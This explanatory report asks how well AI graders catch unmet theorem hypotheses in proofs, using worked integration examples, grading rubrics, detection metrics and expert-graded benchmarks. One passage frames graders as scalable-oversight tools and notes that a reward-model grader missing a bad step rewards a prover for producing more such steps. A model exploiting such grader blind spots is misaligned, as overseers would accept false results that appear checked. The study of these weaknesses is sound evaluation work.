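# Can AI Graders Detect Unmet Hypotheses in Technical and Mathematical Arguments?

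## What an unmet hypothesis is and how graders look for one

In a mathematical theorem, a conclusion follows if certain hypotheses, or conditions, hold. An author who applies the theorem to particular objects, such as a sequence of functions or a graph, can rely on its conclusion only if every hypothesis is true of those objects. A hypothesis that is false of them is an unmet hypothesis, and a step that relies on it does not prove its conclusion, even if the theorem is famous and the author quotes it accurately. The same problem occurs in technical work outside mathematics. For example, a statistical test that assumes independent observations gives unreliable results on a hundred readings from one patient.

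Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, give an example from an AI system. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier Google model, was attempting a research question in representation theory and relied on an integral formula of Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika. The formula is real, but it covers only integrands without a certain twist, and the question was entirely about that twist.

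A human expert can find such a step, but expert checking is slow and expensive. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing reliance on language models as judges instead. A grader is any AI system that judges an argument. It is hard to find out how often graders notice unmet hypotheses, because most studies measure error detection in general and because situations that call for different verdicts can look the same in the written argument.

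### One theorem, three sequences

The dominated convergence theorem, a standard tool of integration theory, shows the difficulty well. It concerns a sequence of functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, here on the interval (0,1), and it has these hypotheses:

- each fₙ is measurable, a mild requirement that practically every function one can write down satisfies;
- at every point x (or every point outside a set of measure zero), fₙ(x) tends to a limit f(x) as n grows;
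- a single function g with a finite integral dominates the whole sequence, meaning that |fₙ(x)| ≤ g(x) for all n and all x.

The conclusion is that the integrals of the fₙ tend to the integral of f, which means we can exchange the limit and the integral.

Suppose a proof contains the sentence "By dominated convergence, the integrals tend to 0." An author could write this sentence about any of the following sequences, which all tend to 0 at every point of (0,1).

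In the first example, fₙ equals n on (0,1/n) and 0 elsewhere. At any fixed x > 0, fₙ(x) is 0 once n reaches 1/x, so the pointwise limit is 0. But every fₙ has integral n × 1/n = 1, so the integrals don't converge to 0 and the sentence is false. The domination hypothesis fails because no integrable g is large enough. At each point, g would have to be at least as large as the largest fₙ, and between 1/(n+1) and 1/n that largest value is n. This interval has length 1/(n(n+1)), so it adds at least 1/(n+1) to the integral of g. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite, so g can't be integrable.

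The powers fₙ(x) = xⁿ, by contrast, all lie between 0 and 1 on (0,1), so the constant function g(x) = 1 dominates them, and its integral over (0,1) is 1. The theorem applies, and the integrals, which equal 1/(n+1), tend to 0. The author only failed to mention g, so the hypothesis is met but unverified, meaning that the argument never checks it.

The awkward example is a slow spike, with fₙ equal to n/log n on (0,1/n) and 0 elsewhere, starting from n = 3. Its area is 1/log n, which tends to 0 (though at n = 1,000,000 it is still about 0.07), so the sentence is true. Yet the dominated convergence theorem does not apply. The heights n/log n increase from n = 3 onwards, so the largest value between 1/(n+1) and 1/n is n/log n, and that interval adds at least 1/((n+1) log n) to the integral of any dominating function. The sum of these terms is also infinite, though it grows only as fast as log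 log n. A correct proof can compute the area directly or cite the Vitali convergence theorem, which replaces domination with a weaker condition, uniform integrability. Roughly, this means that the parts of the functions above a high enough cut-off must carry little area, whatever n is. The slow spike satisfies this condition, but the tall spike doesn't.

A grader gets no help from the proof's wording here and has to check the domination condition against the actual functions. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee ran into this problem with a tool that scans proofs for phrases such as "well-known" or "standard argument" and passes the suspicious sentences to a language model. By their own reading, all eight proofs in their sample rested on at least one unjustified premise, but the tool flagged only four. The four it missed applied a theorem or a manipulation in the wrong setting without using any such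 phrase. Eight proofs from one model is a small sample, but the reason for the misses does not depend on it. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call checking conditions against the setting a reasoning problem, which pattern-matching cannot solve.

### What a fair grader should do

A fair grader rejects a proof that depends on the tall-spike step. The step's conclusion is false, so no added sentence could repair it, and this fatal error invalidates the whole argument.

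A grader should normally accept the argument about the powers xⁿ. The missing check takes a reader a second, and mathematicians leave out such checks on purpose. Andersen's *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (2020), based on interviews with mathematicians about how they referee papers, describes intentional gaps as common, though refereeing limits some kinds of them. Even a careful writer who notes that 1 dominates xⁿ will probably not add that xⁿ is measurable, because nobody doubts it. Recording every such check would make a proof far longer and make it harder to find the one check that might fail.

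How much an author may omit depends on the audience, though. In a first course on integration, finding the dominating function may be the whole exercise, and a teacher could fairly deduct marks for leaving it out. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into a benchmark of 272 university-level problems. Language models grade each proof under two rubrics, a course rubric that calls for textbook definitions and step-by-step derivations, and an expert rubric that permits implicit steps a specialist would find trivial. The argument about the powers could lose marks under the course rubric and keep them all under the expert one, even if the graders agreed about the mathematics. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs with human grades, uses a rule between these two. A proof that skips a step that follows without much reasoning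 loses about one point out of seven and still counts as correct.

For the slow spike, the grader should always report that the theorem does not apply. Whether the whole proof then fails is a judgement about how much work the repair takes. Here it takes one line, since the area is 1/log n. In a longer argument, the fₙ might be solutions of a differential equation with no formula for their area. Finding another way to prove the limit could then be most of the work, in which case the same mistake would make the proof fail. The grader should not pass the step on the grounds that the conclusion is true, because that would ignore the proof.

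Real grading instructions differ on where these lines fall. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually explicit ones. A proof need not restate the conditions of a theorem it cites, but the grader must look up the theorem's exact wording, list every condition and decide whether each one holds. If any condition fails, or if the grader cannot confirm it after an honest effort, the verdict is "incorrect". Under that rule, a grader would accept the powers and reject the tall spike. The instructions conflict on the slow spike, because another clause allows slips that a careful reader can repair on the spot.

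Naik and colleagues include a stricter test among their prompts. Under the heading "Theorem Usage Analysis", the model must reject a proof if any condition of a theorem "is not verified for a specific application". Read literally, this rule rejects the proof about the powers. But it decides only one of twelve votes, and a proof passes with eight, so it cannot by itself fail a sound proof or stop the one about the tall spike. Another prompt in the same set has the model check that all conditions "are met" but forgive trivial gaps, so the twelve votes mix two standards.

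The confusion also affects the labels researchers use to count errors. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a category called "theorem misapplication" for cases where a model invokes a theorem "without verifying its prerequisites or while violating them", so a count in that category cannot distinguish an unmet hypothesis from an unverified one. Graders do err on the strict side. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs at its highest reasoning setting, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating conventional omissions or harmless notation as real errors. Excessive strictness covers more than demanding written checks of hypotheses, but it would include a grader's rejection of the powers.

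### Kinds of grader

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives a problem, a proof and instructions, and returns a verdict with reasons. Naik and colleagues use prompted judges, as do Barkallah and colleagues, who first have a model rewrite the proof as small blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion. When a block uses an earlier result, the judge can then check whether the proof has established that result's premises.

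A rubric grader works from a marking scheme that lists what earns or loses points. With the prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026), a model looks for each step of the scheme in the proof, decides whether the proof carries it out rigorously enough, and adds up the points. Adding up is risky where hypotheses are concerned, since a proof can contain every item on the list and still apply its main theorem to the wrong object. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that applied Hall's theorem, a result about when everyone in one group can have a distinct partner in another, to a graph that the proof had set up wrongly. The proof deserved no points. A grader that credited the rubric items one at a time overlooked that the bad graph undid everything built on it. (Strictly, the fault lies in the object and not in a particular condition, but a grader needs the same comparison to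 find it.)

A trained verifier is a model with further training in checking arguments. Kong and colleagues trained theirs on about 2,000 expert annotations. During training, a second model scored each verdict by how closely its stated reasons matched the expert's, so that an "incorrect" verdict that was right by luck scored lower than one with the correct diagnosis.

A reward model is a grader whose scores developers use to train another model or to choose among its outputs. The term refers mainly to how a grader is used, so a prompted judge or a trained verifier becomes a reward model once developers use its scores in training. Process reward models, a common type, score individual steps, not only the final answer.

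A debate judge decides between two models that argue opposite sides, and is usually weaker than either of them. A proof checker, such as the one in the language Lean, is an ordinary program rather than an AI system. It lets an author use a theorem's conclusion only after supplying a proof of each hypothesis. Someone must first rewrite the argument in a formal language, a task called formalisation.

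All of these are candidate tools for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI work that the supervisor could not fully evaluate unaided. Unmet hypotheses are a difficult test of any such method, because a supervisor who doesn't know the Jacquet–Piatetski-Shapiro–Shalika formula cannot know that the twist matters and will rely on the grader. If the grader misses it too, the supervisor may accept a false result that appears to have been independently checked. A miss matters more when the grader is a reward model, because training then rewards the proof-writing model for the bad step, and that model may well learn to produce more like it.

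### Catch rate, acceptance rate and balanced F1

For a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts, the catch rate is the share of invalid proofs it rejects, and the acceptance rate is the share of valid proofs it accepts. Neither rate means much alone, since a grader that rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates (twice their product divided by their sum), so it is high only when both are high.

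Suppose a test set has thirty proofs, ten about each of the three sequences, and none of them mentions a dominating function. If the proofs about the slow spikes count as invalid, twenty proofs are invalid and ten are valid. Three imaginary graders might score as follows.

| How the grader decides | Tall spikes rejected | Slow spikes rejected | Powers accepted | Catch rate | Acceptance rate | Balanced F1 |
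|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects unless the proof writes out the check | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Considers only whether the conclusion is true | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Compares the conditions with the functions, with some mistakes | 9 | 7 | 9 | 80% | 90% | 85% |

Naik and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the ordinary average of the two rates, which would give the grader in the top row 50%, whereas balanced F1 gives it 0%. The middle row is more worrying because a grader that has never examined a hypothesis still scores 67%, and it would score 100% if all twenty invalid proofs were tall spikes. A grader can therefore score high on a general benchmark without being able to check hypotheses at all, depending on which errors the benchmark contains.

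Several papers call the catch rate the true negative rate (TNR) and the acceptance rate the true positive rate (TPR). Related terms can have opposite meanings in different papers. Kong and colleagues use "false negative" for a valid proof that the grader rejects, while Naik and colleagues use it for a flawed proof that the grader accepts.

A plain catch rate also counts rejections whose stated reason is wrong. For example, a grader could reject a tall-spike proof over its notation and still be counted as catching the error. Kong and colleagues therefore also compute a stricter rate, which counts a rejection only if the grader's explanation agrees with the experts' account of the error. Across the eleven model configurations they tested, the average catch rate was 12.3 percentage points lower under the stricter count.

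Finally, benchmarks define "invalid" differently. Kong and colleagues count a proof as correct only if the experts found no error, not even one that a small correction would fix. On two of their three datasets, Naik and colleagues require full marks, 7 out of 7. *The Open Proof Corpus* requires only 5 out of 7. If a proof's only flaw is a slow spike with a one-line repair, a grader that accepts it would be marked wrong by the standard of Kong and colleagues but could well be marked right by that of *The Open Proof Corpus*.

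## Theory: why a missing condition is hard to catch

### Obligations

A theorem usually has the form "H₁ and H₂ and … and Hₖ imply C", where the Hs are its hypotheses and C is its conclusion. An author applies it in a context, which consists of the problem's assumptions, the definitions and everything the proof has established so far. The author first matches objects in the proof to the theorem's variables (this sequence is the fₙ, this interval is the domain), which turns each hypothesis into a specific claim about those objects. Each claim is an obligation, meaning that it must follow from the context. Once all k obligations are met, the author can add C to the context and continue the proof.

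Dominated convergence creates three obligations: measurability, a pointwise limit and an integrable dominating function. With the tall spikes, the context implies the first two, but the third is false. An obligation can also fail because the context is too weak to imply it. For example, a proof might concern an arbitrary sequence of continuous functions that tends to 0 at every point. Some such sequences have an integrable dominating function, but a single one that doesn't is enough to make the step invalid.

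Barkallah and colleagues base their block format on nearly the same definition. *QED* (2026), a system of AI agents that writes and checks proofs, goes further with theorems from the literature. The proof must declare a tree of subgoals that includes every condition of every cited theorem as a separate subgoal.

### Recalling, matching and deriving

To check an obligation, a grader has to recall the theorem exactly, match its hypotheses to the setting, and prove that each one holds there. A grader that does two of these perfectly can still accept a bad step if it gets the third wrong.

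A grader can miss an unmet condition because it doesn't remember the whole theorem. Dini's theorem, for example, says that if continuous functions on a compact set, such as a closed interval, decrease at every point to a continuous limit, then they converge uniformly, which means that the largest gap between fₙ and the limit tends to 0. The powers xⁿ on (0,1) satisfy every condition except compactness, but they don't converge uniformly, because for every n, xⁿ gets arbitrarily close to 1 as x approaches 1. A grader that remembers the theorem without the word "compact" can check every other condition correctly and still accept a proof that applies the theorem to xⁿ.

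Recall can fail even for a result from earlier in the same proof. Barkallah and colleagues describe an attempt at an Olympiad problem in which a proposition showed that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma used the proposition as if it showed that all nonzero elements of the set have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the proposition and has elements of both signs.

Matching often goes wrong when one word has two meanings. To exchange limit and integral on (0,1), the bounded convergence theorem requires a single constant that bounds every function at every point. Suppose a proof shows only that the tall spikes fₙ are bounded at each point, because fₙ(x) never exceeds 1/x. That bound grows without limit as x approaches 0. A grader that matches the word "bounded" in the theorem to the same word in the proof may accept a condition that fails.

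Deriving is the hard part in the slow spikes example. A grader can know the theorem and see that it needs an integrable dominating function, but still wrongly guess that one exists because the areas shrink to 0. To check, it has to add up a series that diverges extremely slowly.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, treat checking a lemma's assumptions as a separate task. Their models output separate verdicts on whether the assumptions hold and whether the lemma's conclusion would help. When they altered statements to make lemmas inapplicable, they labelled only whether the assumptions held, because whether a lemma helps, unlike whether it applies, depends on the author's strategy.

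### Nothing on the page to object to

Here is a short argument about the slow spikes. "The functions fₙ are measurable and tend to 0 at every point of (0,1). For a dominated sequence, the dominated convergence theorem lets us exchange the limit and the integral. The integrals of the fₙ therefore tend to 0."

Each of the three sentences is true on its own, so a grader that checks them one at a time will pass them all. The argument also needs some integrable g to dominate the sequence, but the author never claims that one does. If the author had claimed this, the grader would have had a false statement to find. An unmet hypothesis is therefore often an error of omission, and the grader has to work out from the theorem what the argument should have stated.

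Language models have been poor at noticing missing text outside mathematics. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. Three models that were good at spotting inserted lines scored 56.9% lower on average at spotting removed ones. Marking each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from the attention mechanism, which models use to look up relevant pieces of their input, because there is nothing to look up where text is missing. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

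In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) study a task closer to grading, in which judges compared AI-written clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. They measured how reliably a judge scored a flawed note below its correct version, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs got between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact. New wording and voting didn't fix this. It helped to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note, but even the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

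The equivalent for proofs is to list a theorem's hypotheses and check them one by one. This is harder than the clinical judges' task because they had the transcript in front of them, and the hypotheses of a cited theorem may appear nowhere in the proof. A missing sentence in a proof is also often harmless, as with the powers xⁿ, so a grader who notices the gap still has to find out whether the condition holds. Neither study used mathematics, so they make the mechanism plausible but don't show how often graders catch unmet hypotheses.

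Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, split the chance of a miss into two parts:

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it, given that it is exposed)

An error is exposed if it appears in the written argument as something a correct judge would reject. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of states and requires a stated justification for every change between them, so an unstated premise shows up as an unexplained change. They predict that this helps with hidden premises but not with misapplied theorems, because the theorem is already visible and the judge still has to decide whether its hypotheses hold. Their test with planted errors fits the prediction, but it included only 14 misapplied theorems. The judges caught 13 with the rewriting and 13 without.

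The distinction between the two kinds of error seems less sharp than that, though. Saldivar and Slivinski require every premise a theorem needs to appear in the preceding state. Following this rule would mean writing "some integrable g dominates the sequence" as a separate claim, which would expose the error. But a language model does the rewriting, and it can write down only the hypotheses it recalls.

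### Long proofs

Suppose a proof has 60 obligations and the grader has a 1% chance of missing each one, meaning that it would accept the condition even if it were false. If the misses are independent, the probability that the grader checks all 60 properly is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a general bound for chains of fallible steps, which puts this probability between 40% and 99% without assuming independence.

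If exactly one hypothesis is unmet, the grader misses it 1% of the time, however many sound obligations surround it, so it does not accept 45% of bad long proofs. But long proofs are more likely to be invalid to begin with, because an author who gets each obligation right 99% of the time writes a fully correct 60-obligation proof only 55% of the time. False alarms add up in the same way. A grader that wrongly objects to 1% of sound obligations rejects 45% of valid 60-obligation proofs. To accept 95% of them, it must object to fewer than one sound obligation in a thousand. The easy way to achieve this is to let doubtful steps pass, which raises the miss rate.

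There is also no reason to expect the miss rate to stay at 1% as proofs grow. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a model checking one long proof in a simple logical notation must solve dozens or hundreds of small inference problems and keep track of which assumptions are available at each point. Barkallah and colleagues prove that if a proof consists of suitably small blocks, the amount of text needed for each check does not grow with the proof, but a longer proof still needs more checks.

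### Repeated passes

One remedy is to grade the proof several times and reject it if any pass finds an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this rule pessimistic verification. Suppose the passes are independent. If each pass catches a given error with probability q, then n passes catch it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If each pass accepts a valid proof with probability a, then all n accept it with probability aⁿ.

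Majority voting works much worse here. With q = 30%, five independent passes catch the error 83% of the time under the pessimistic rule, but a majority of the five catches it only 16% of the time. Voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely, and for a subtle error that verdict is "correct".

Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose that 15% of invalid proofs contain an error that no pass can find, and that each pass catches about 91% of the rest. A single pass then catches 77%, the same as a grader with no blind spot and q = 77%, but the two catch rates soon diverge as passes are added. The last column shows what happens to valid proofs if each pass independently accepts 81.4% of them.

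| Passes | Catch rate, independent passes | Catch rate, shared blind spot | Acceptance rate, independent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0% | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 94.7% | 84.2% | 66.3% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 8 | 99.999% | 85.0% | 19.3% |

The starting rates in the table come from the verifier that Kong and colleagues trained. After eight passes, its measured catch rate was 85.0% and its acceptance rate was 79.4%. (The 15% was chosen to match these results, so the agreement in the third column is not evidence.) Both rates moved far less than independence predicts, which suggests the verifier mostly repeated its verdicts.

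How much another grading pass helps catch an unmet hypothesis probably depends on why the grader missed it. A grader that made a slip in a derivation may not repeat it. But a model that has learned Dini's theorem without the compactness condition will likely omit that condition every time, so checking the theorem in a textbook would help more than eight more passes.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one everyday sentence follows from another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. With the measured φ of 0.391, the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items,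 compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The exact numbers may not carry over to theorems, because everyday sentences leave room for disagreement that theorems don't. In a comparison of AI reviewers, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that two passes of the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for different models. Checking whether models agree also can't reveal a blind spot they share, because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, errors that are shared and consistent with one another leave no contradiction to detect.

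Changing the instructions may help more. Naik and colleagues searched for a set of prompts that together would catch the errors in 140 flawed proofs. An open-source model caught 108 of them with the strictest single prompt and all but three with the full set of twelve. These results overstate how well the method works, because the search refined the prompts on those same proofs and some of the prompts rejected more than a third of valid proofs. Still, they show that a model can find errors with one prompt that it misses with another.

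### What an acceptance is worth

Someone who has just received an accepted proof wants to know how likely it is to be invalid. That depends on the grader's two rates and also on how many of the submitted proofs were invalid in the first place. If the invalid share is p, the acceptance rate is a and the catch rate is c, Bayes' rule gives

P(invalid, given accepted) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)a]

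Take a = 78.9% and c = 73.3%, which Kong and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

| Invalid share of submissions | Invalid share of accepted proofs | Valid share of rejected proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 72% |
| 50% | 25% | 22% |
| 90% | 75% | 3% |

Aksu puts the same rule in terms of odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by a/(1 − c), which here is 0.789/0.267, or about 3. If half of the submissions are valid, confidence exceeds 99% only after five independent acceptances, and by then 69% of the valid proofs have been rejected.

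The 75% in the bottom row matters most for hard problems, where valid proofs are rare. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are valid and the model keeps trying until the grader accepts one. It will need about three attempts on average, and the accepted proof will be invalid three times out of four.

These rates cover errors of all kinds. If graders caught 40% of unmet hypotheses, for example, an acceptance would be weak evidence that a proof has none, multiplying the odds by only about 1.3.

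### Is checking easier than proving?

Naik and colleagues note that people often regard verification as easier than generation. Finding a proof may take years of false starts, while a reader of the finished proof only has to follow it. But this argument assumes that everything the reader needs is on the page, which is not true when the proof leaves out a condition.

Many conditions are easy to check, such as that xⁿ is bounded by 1 on (0,1) or that a polynomial is continuous. Others are easy to check only if the argument includes the right evidence. Suppose a theorem applies to graphs with a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every vertex exactly once. If the argument gives the cycle, a grader can check it quickly. Otherwise the grader has to find one, and no known method is fast for every graph. Some conditions can't be checked by any general method. For example, a theorem may require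 a group to be nontrivial, but no algorithm can decide, for every finite list of generators and relations, whether the group they define is trivial.

Checking a condition can also be as hard as solving the problem itself. One question that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee gave to Gemini was whether a probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that both assign probability zero to the same events. The two are not equivalent. In one attempt, Gemini took as a premise that the measure is equivalent to a simpler, Gaussian one, called this "a fundamental result", and reasoned correctly from there to the wrong answer. That premise is false, and whether it holds was the point at issue. A grader who doesn't already know the premise is false has to solve more or less the whole problem to reject the proof.

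So when an author leaves out a hard condition, the grader has to try to prove it and can make a prover's mistakes. Naik and colleagues found judges that invented a missing justification and then accepted the proof because of it. Kong and colleagues also found a link between proving and grading when they tested eleven model configurations on both tasks, using 31 exam problems. The rank correlation between proving and catch rate was 0.784, so the better provers were also better at rejecting invalid proofs. The correlation between proving and balanced F1 was only 0.214, because some of the strongest provers also rejected many valid proofs. Eleven configurations is a small sample, and the errors were of all kinds, not just missing conditions.

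A grader can avoid the extra proving by rejecting any proof that leaves out a condition, unless the condition is easy to decide. Checking is then easier than proving again, but the grader will also reject some valid proofs that omit a true condition that is hard to decide. In debate, a rival model could supply the missing derivation or a counterexample. The rule still works only if the grader knows that the condition exists.

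## Benchmarks of model-written proofs graded by experts

Researchers can test whether AI graders recognize a theorem's conditions in practice by having mathematicians mark a large set of model-written proofs and comparing the two sets of verdicts. Several groups have done this since 2025. They report overall catch rates, some counts of error types and a few individual proofs in which a condition was missing, but no catch rate for unmet hypotheses.

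### Competition proofs in 2025

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, 13 judges with a background in olympiad mathematics marked 5,062 proofs, about 84% of them at high-school level. On a test set of 292 proofs, OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time, nearly as often as two humans who marked the same proof agreed with each other (90.4%). But only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected every proof would have agreed with the human label 64% of the time.

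Four models graded both their own proofs and those of other models, and three of them graded their own least accurately. OpenAI's o3, for example, judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, against 85–88% of the other models' proofs. A model that misses the same condition when writing a proof and when grading it would produce this pattern, but so would other weaknesses that affect both tasks.

In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 200 problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the mistakes into categories. Among the four most common was "hidden assumption", which covers theorems and operations "whose hypotheses have not been established or stated". Models therefore seem to leave conditions unestablished quite often. The results give little evidence of how well AI graders detect such gaps,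 because any that Gemini overlooked went uncounted. Human experts checked only Gemini's pass-or-fail verdicts, which erred towards strictness.

The category also mixes unmet hypotheses with unverified ones. One of its examples is exchanging a limit and an integral without proving uniform convergence. The powers xⁿ do not converge uniformly on (0,1), yet the exchange is valid for them. A grader that took the example literally would object to a sound argument.

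### 888 proofs from advanced mathematics

Kong and colleagues used harder material, where theorems tend to have more conditions. The problems came from university and doctoral exams, a college contest and textbook exercises. Experts with PhD-level training marked 888 model-written proofs. Because a model's proof often contains a small slip before the error that matters, they read past the first mistake and recorded the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. Their instructions give an invalid theorem application as an example of a fatal error and a small omitted justification as an example of a recoverable one.

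One published example is an attempted proof that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The proof used Lagrange multipliers to show that a curve of shortest perimeter must have constant curvature and therefore be a circle, and concluded that the circle is the shortest. This works only if a shortest curve exists, which the proof never showed. (Similar reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, since every whole number above 1 has a larger square and so can't be the largest.) The expert marked the step as fatal. A shortest curve does exist, so the hypothesis is unverified rather than unmet, but proving that it exists is a large part of the problem.

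Besides counting verdicts, Kong and colleagues had a second model compare each grader's reasons with the expert's. A correct rejection earns full credit if the grader found all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it found the first fatal error but missed smaller ones or added a few false ones, and 0.5 if its reasons were largely wrong. The table calls the catch rate with reasons "catch credit" because it is an average of these credits, not a share of proofs. All figures are percentages, and "xhigh" is GPT-5.5's highest reasoning setting.

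| Grader | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Balanced F1 | Catch credit | Balanced F1 with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 78.4 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 63.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 50.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 43.0 | 58.5 |
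| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 30.7 | 46.4 |

The highest balanced F1 with reasons is only 65.1, and the top two graders are nearly tied. All eleven configurations were available by July 2026, so newer models may do better.

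GPT-5.5-xhigh rejects more invalid proofs than Claude Opus 4.8, but also more valid ones. It rejects 73% of invalid proofs and 21% of valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejects 38% of invalid proofs and fewer than 4% of valid ones. If half of all submissions are valid, GPT-5.5-xhigh is right in 75% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections, compared with 61% and 91% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5-xhigh is therefore the better choice when users need to rely on acceptances, and Claude Opus 4.8 is better when they need to rely on rejections.

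When reasons counted, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell only from 37.9 to 35.0, while GPT-5.5-xhigh's fell from 73.3 to 55.1. Because graders gave partial credit, the 55.1 could mean that GPT-5.5-xhigh had roughly the right reason for nearly all of the 73% of invalid proofs it rejected, at 0.75 credit each. It could also mean that GPT-5.5-xhigh earned full credit on about 37% of invalid proofs and half credit on another 36%, which it rejected for largely wrong reasons. By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected between 32% and 38% of invalid proofs for roughly the right reason. GPT-5.5-xhigh's lead in such rejections could therefore be anywhere from negligible to very large.

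A proof with only a recoverable error counts as invalid here, so accepting a proof with a harmless sign error counts against a grader as much as accepting one that misapplies a theorem. Kong and colleagues don't report a separate catch rate for fatal errors, and some of the proofs that Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted may have contained only recoverable ones.

How the proofs were chosen matters more for unmet hypotheses. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the weakest grader in the table, checked each candidate proof several times, and only proofs on which its verdicts varied were kept. This removes easy cases, but it may also remove errors that the model always misses. For instance, if the model has learned Dini's theorem without the compactness condition, it will accept a proof with that error every time, and the proof will be dropped as too easy. The benchmark may therefore contain too few of the unmet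 hypotheses that are hardest for a model to catch.

### One assumption error among 112 misses

Kong and colleagues sorted the errors in two models' failed proofs by type, and did the same for the invalid proofs that the models accepted as graders. Assumption errors, the category closest to unmet hypotheses, are unjustified assumptions and misapplied theorems. The table gives the number of proofs with each type of error.

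| Type of error | GPT-5.5-xhigh: own failed proofs | GPT-5.5-xhigh: invalid proofs accepted | Intern-S2: own failed proofs | Intern-S2: invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | 10 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Theorem misapplication | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unjustified logical leap | 13 | 51 | 41 | 100 |
| Incomplete argument | 1 | 14 | 10 | 45 |
| All other types | 68 | 46 | 109 | 101 |
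| Total | 94 | 112 | 177 | 251 |

Assumption errors make up 12.8% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's own failures but only 0.9% of the errors it missed as a grader. The 0.9% is a share of misses, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5-xhigh catches nearly all assumption errors. Calculating a catch rate also requires the number of assumption errors among all the invalid proofs it graded, which the paper doesn't give, even in its appendices. Judging by the published rates, the benchmark contains a little over 400 invalid proofs. One missed assumption error would mean a catch rate of 98% if 50 of those proofs had such errors, but only 50% if two did.

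Intern-S2-Preview-35B graded the same proofs and missed five assumption errors, so the benchmark contains at least five. GPT-5.5-xhigh therefore caught at least 80% of them, if the labels are consistent. The results don't establish a minimum catch rate for theorem misapplications alone, because each model missed one, possibly in the same proof, and the benchmark may contain no others.

Only two of the twelve failures behind the 12.8% were theorem misapplications. In the other ten, GPT-5.5-xhigh added a condition that the problem didn't grant, such as assuming that a subspace has finite dimension. Adding a condition can make a theorem applicable, but the resulting proof covers only a special case. An automatic verifier, rather than an expert, decided which proofs had failed, so the 94 failures leave out any proof that the verifier passed because it overlooked an unmet hypothesis.

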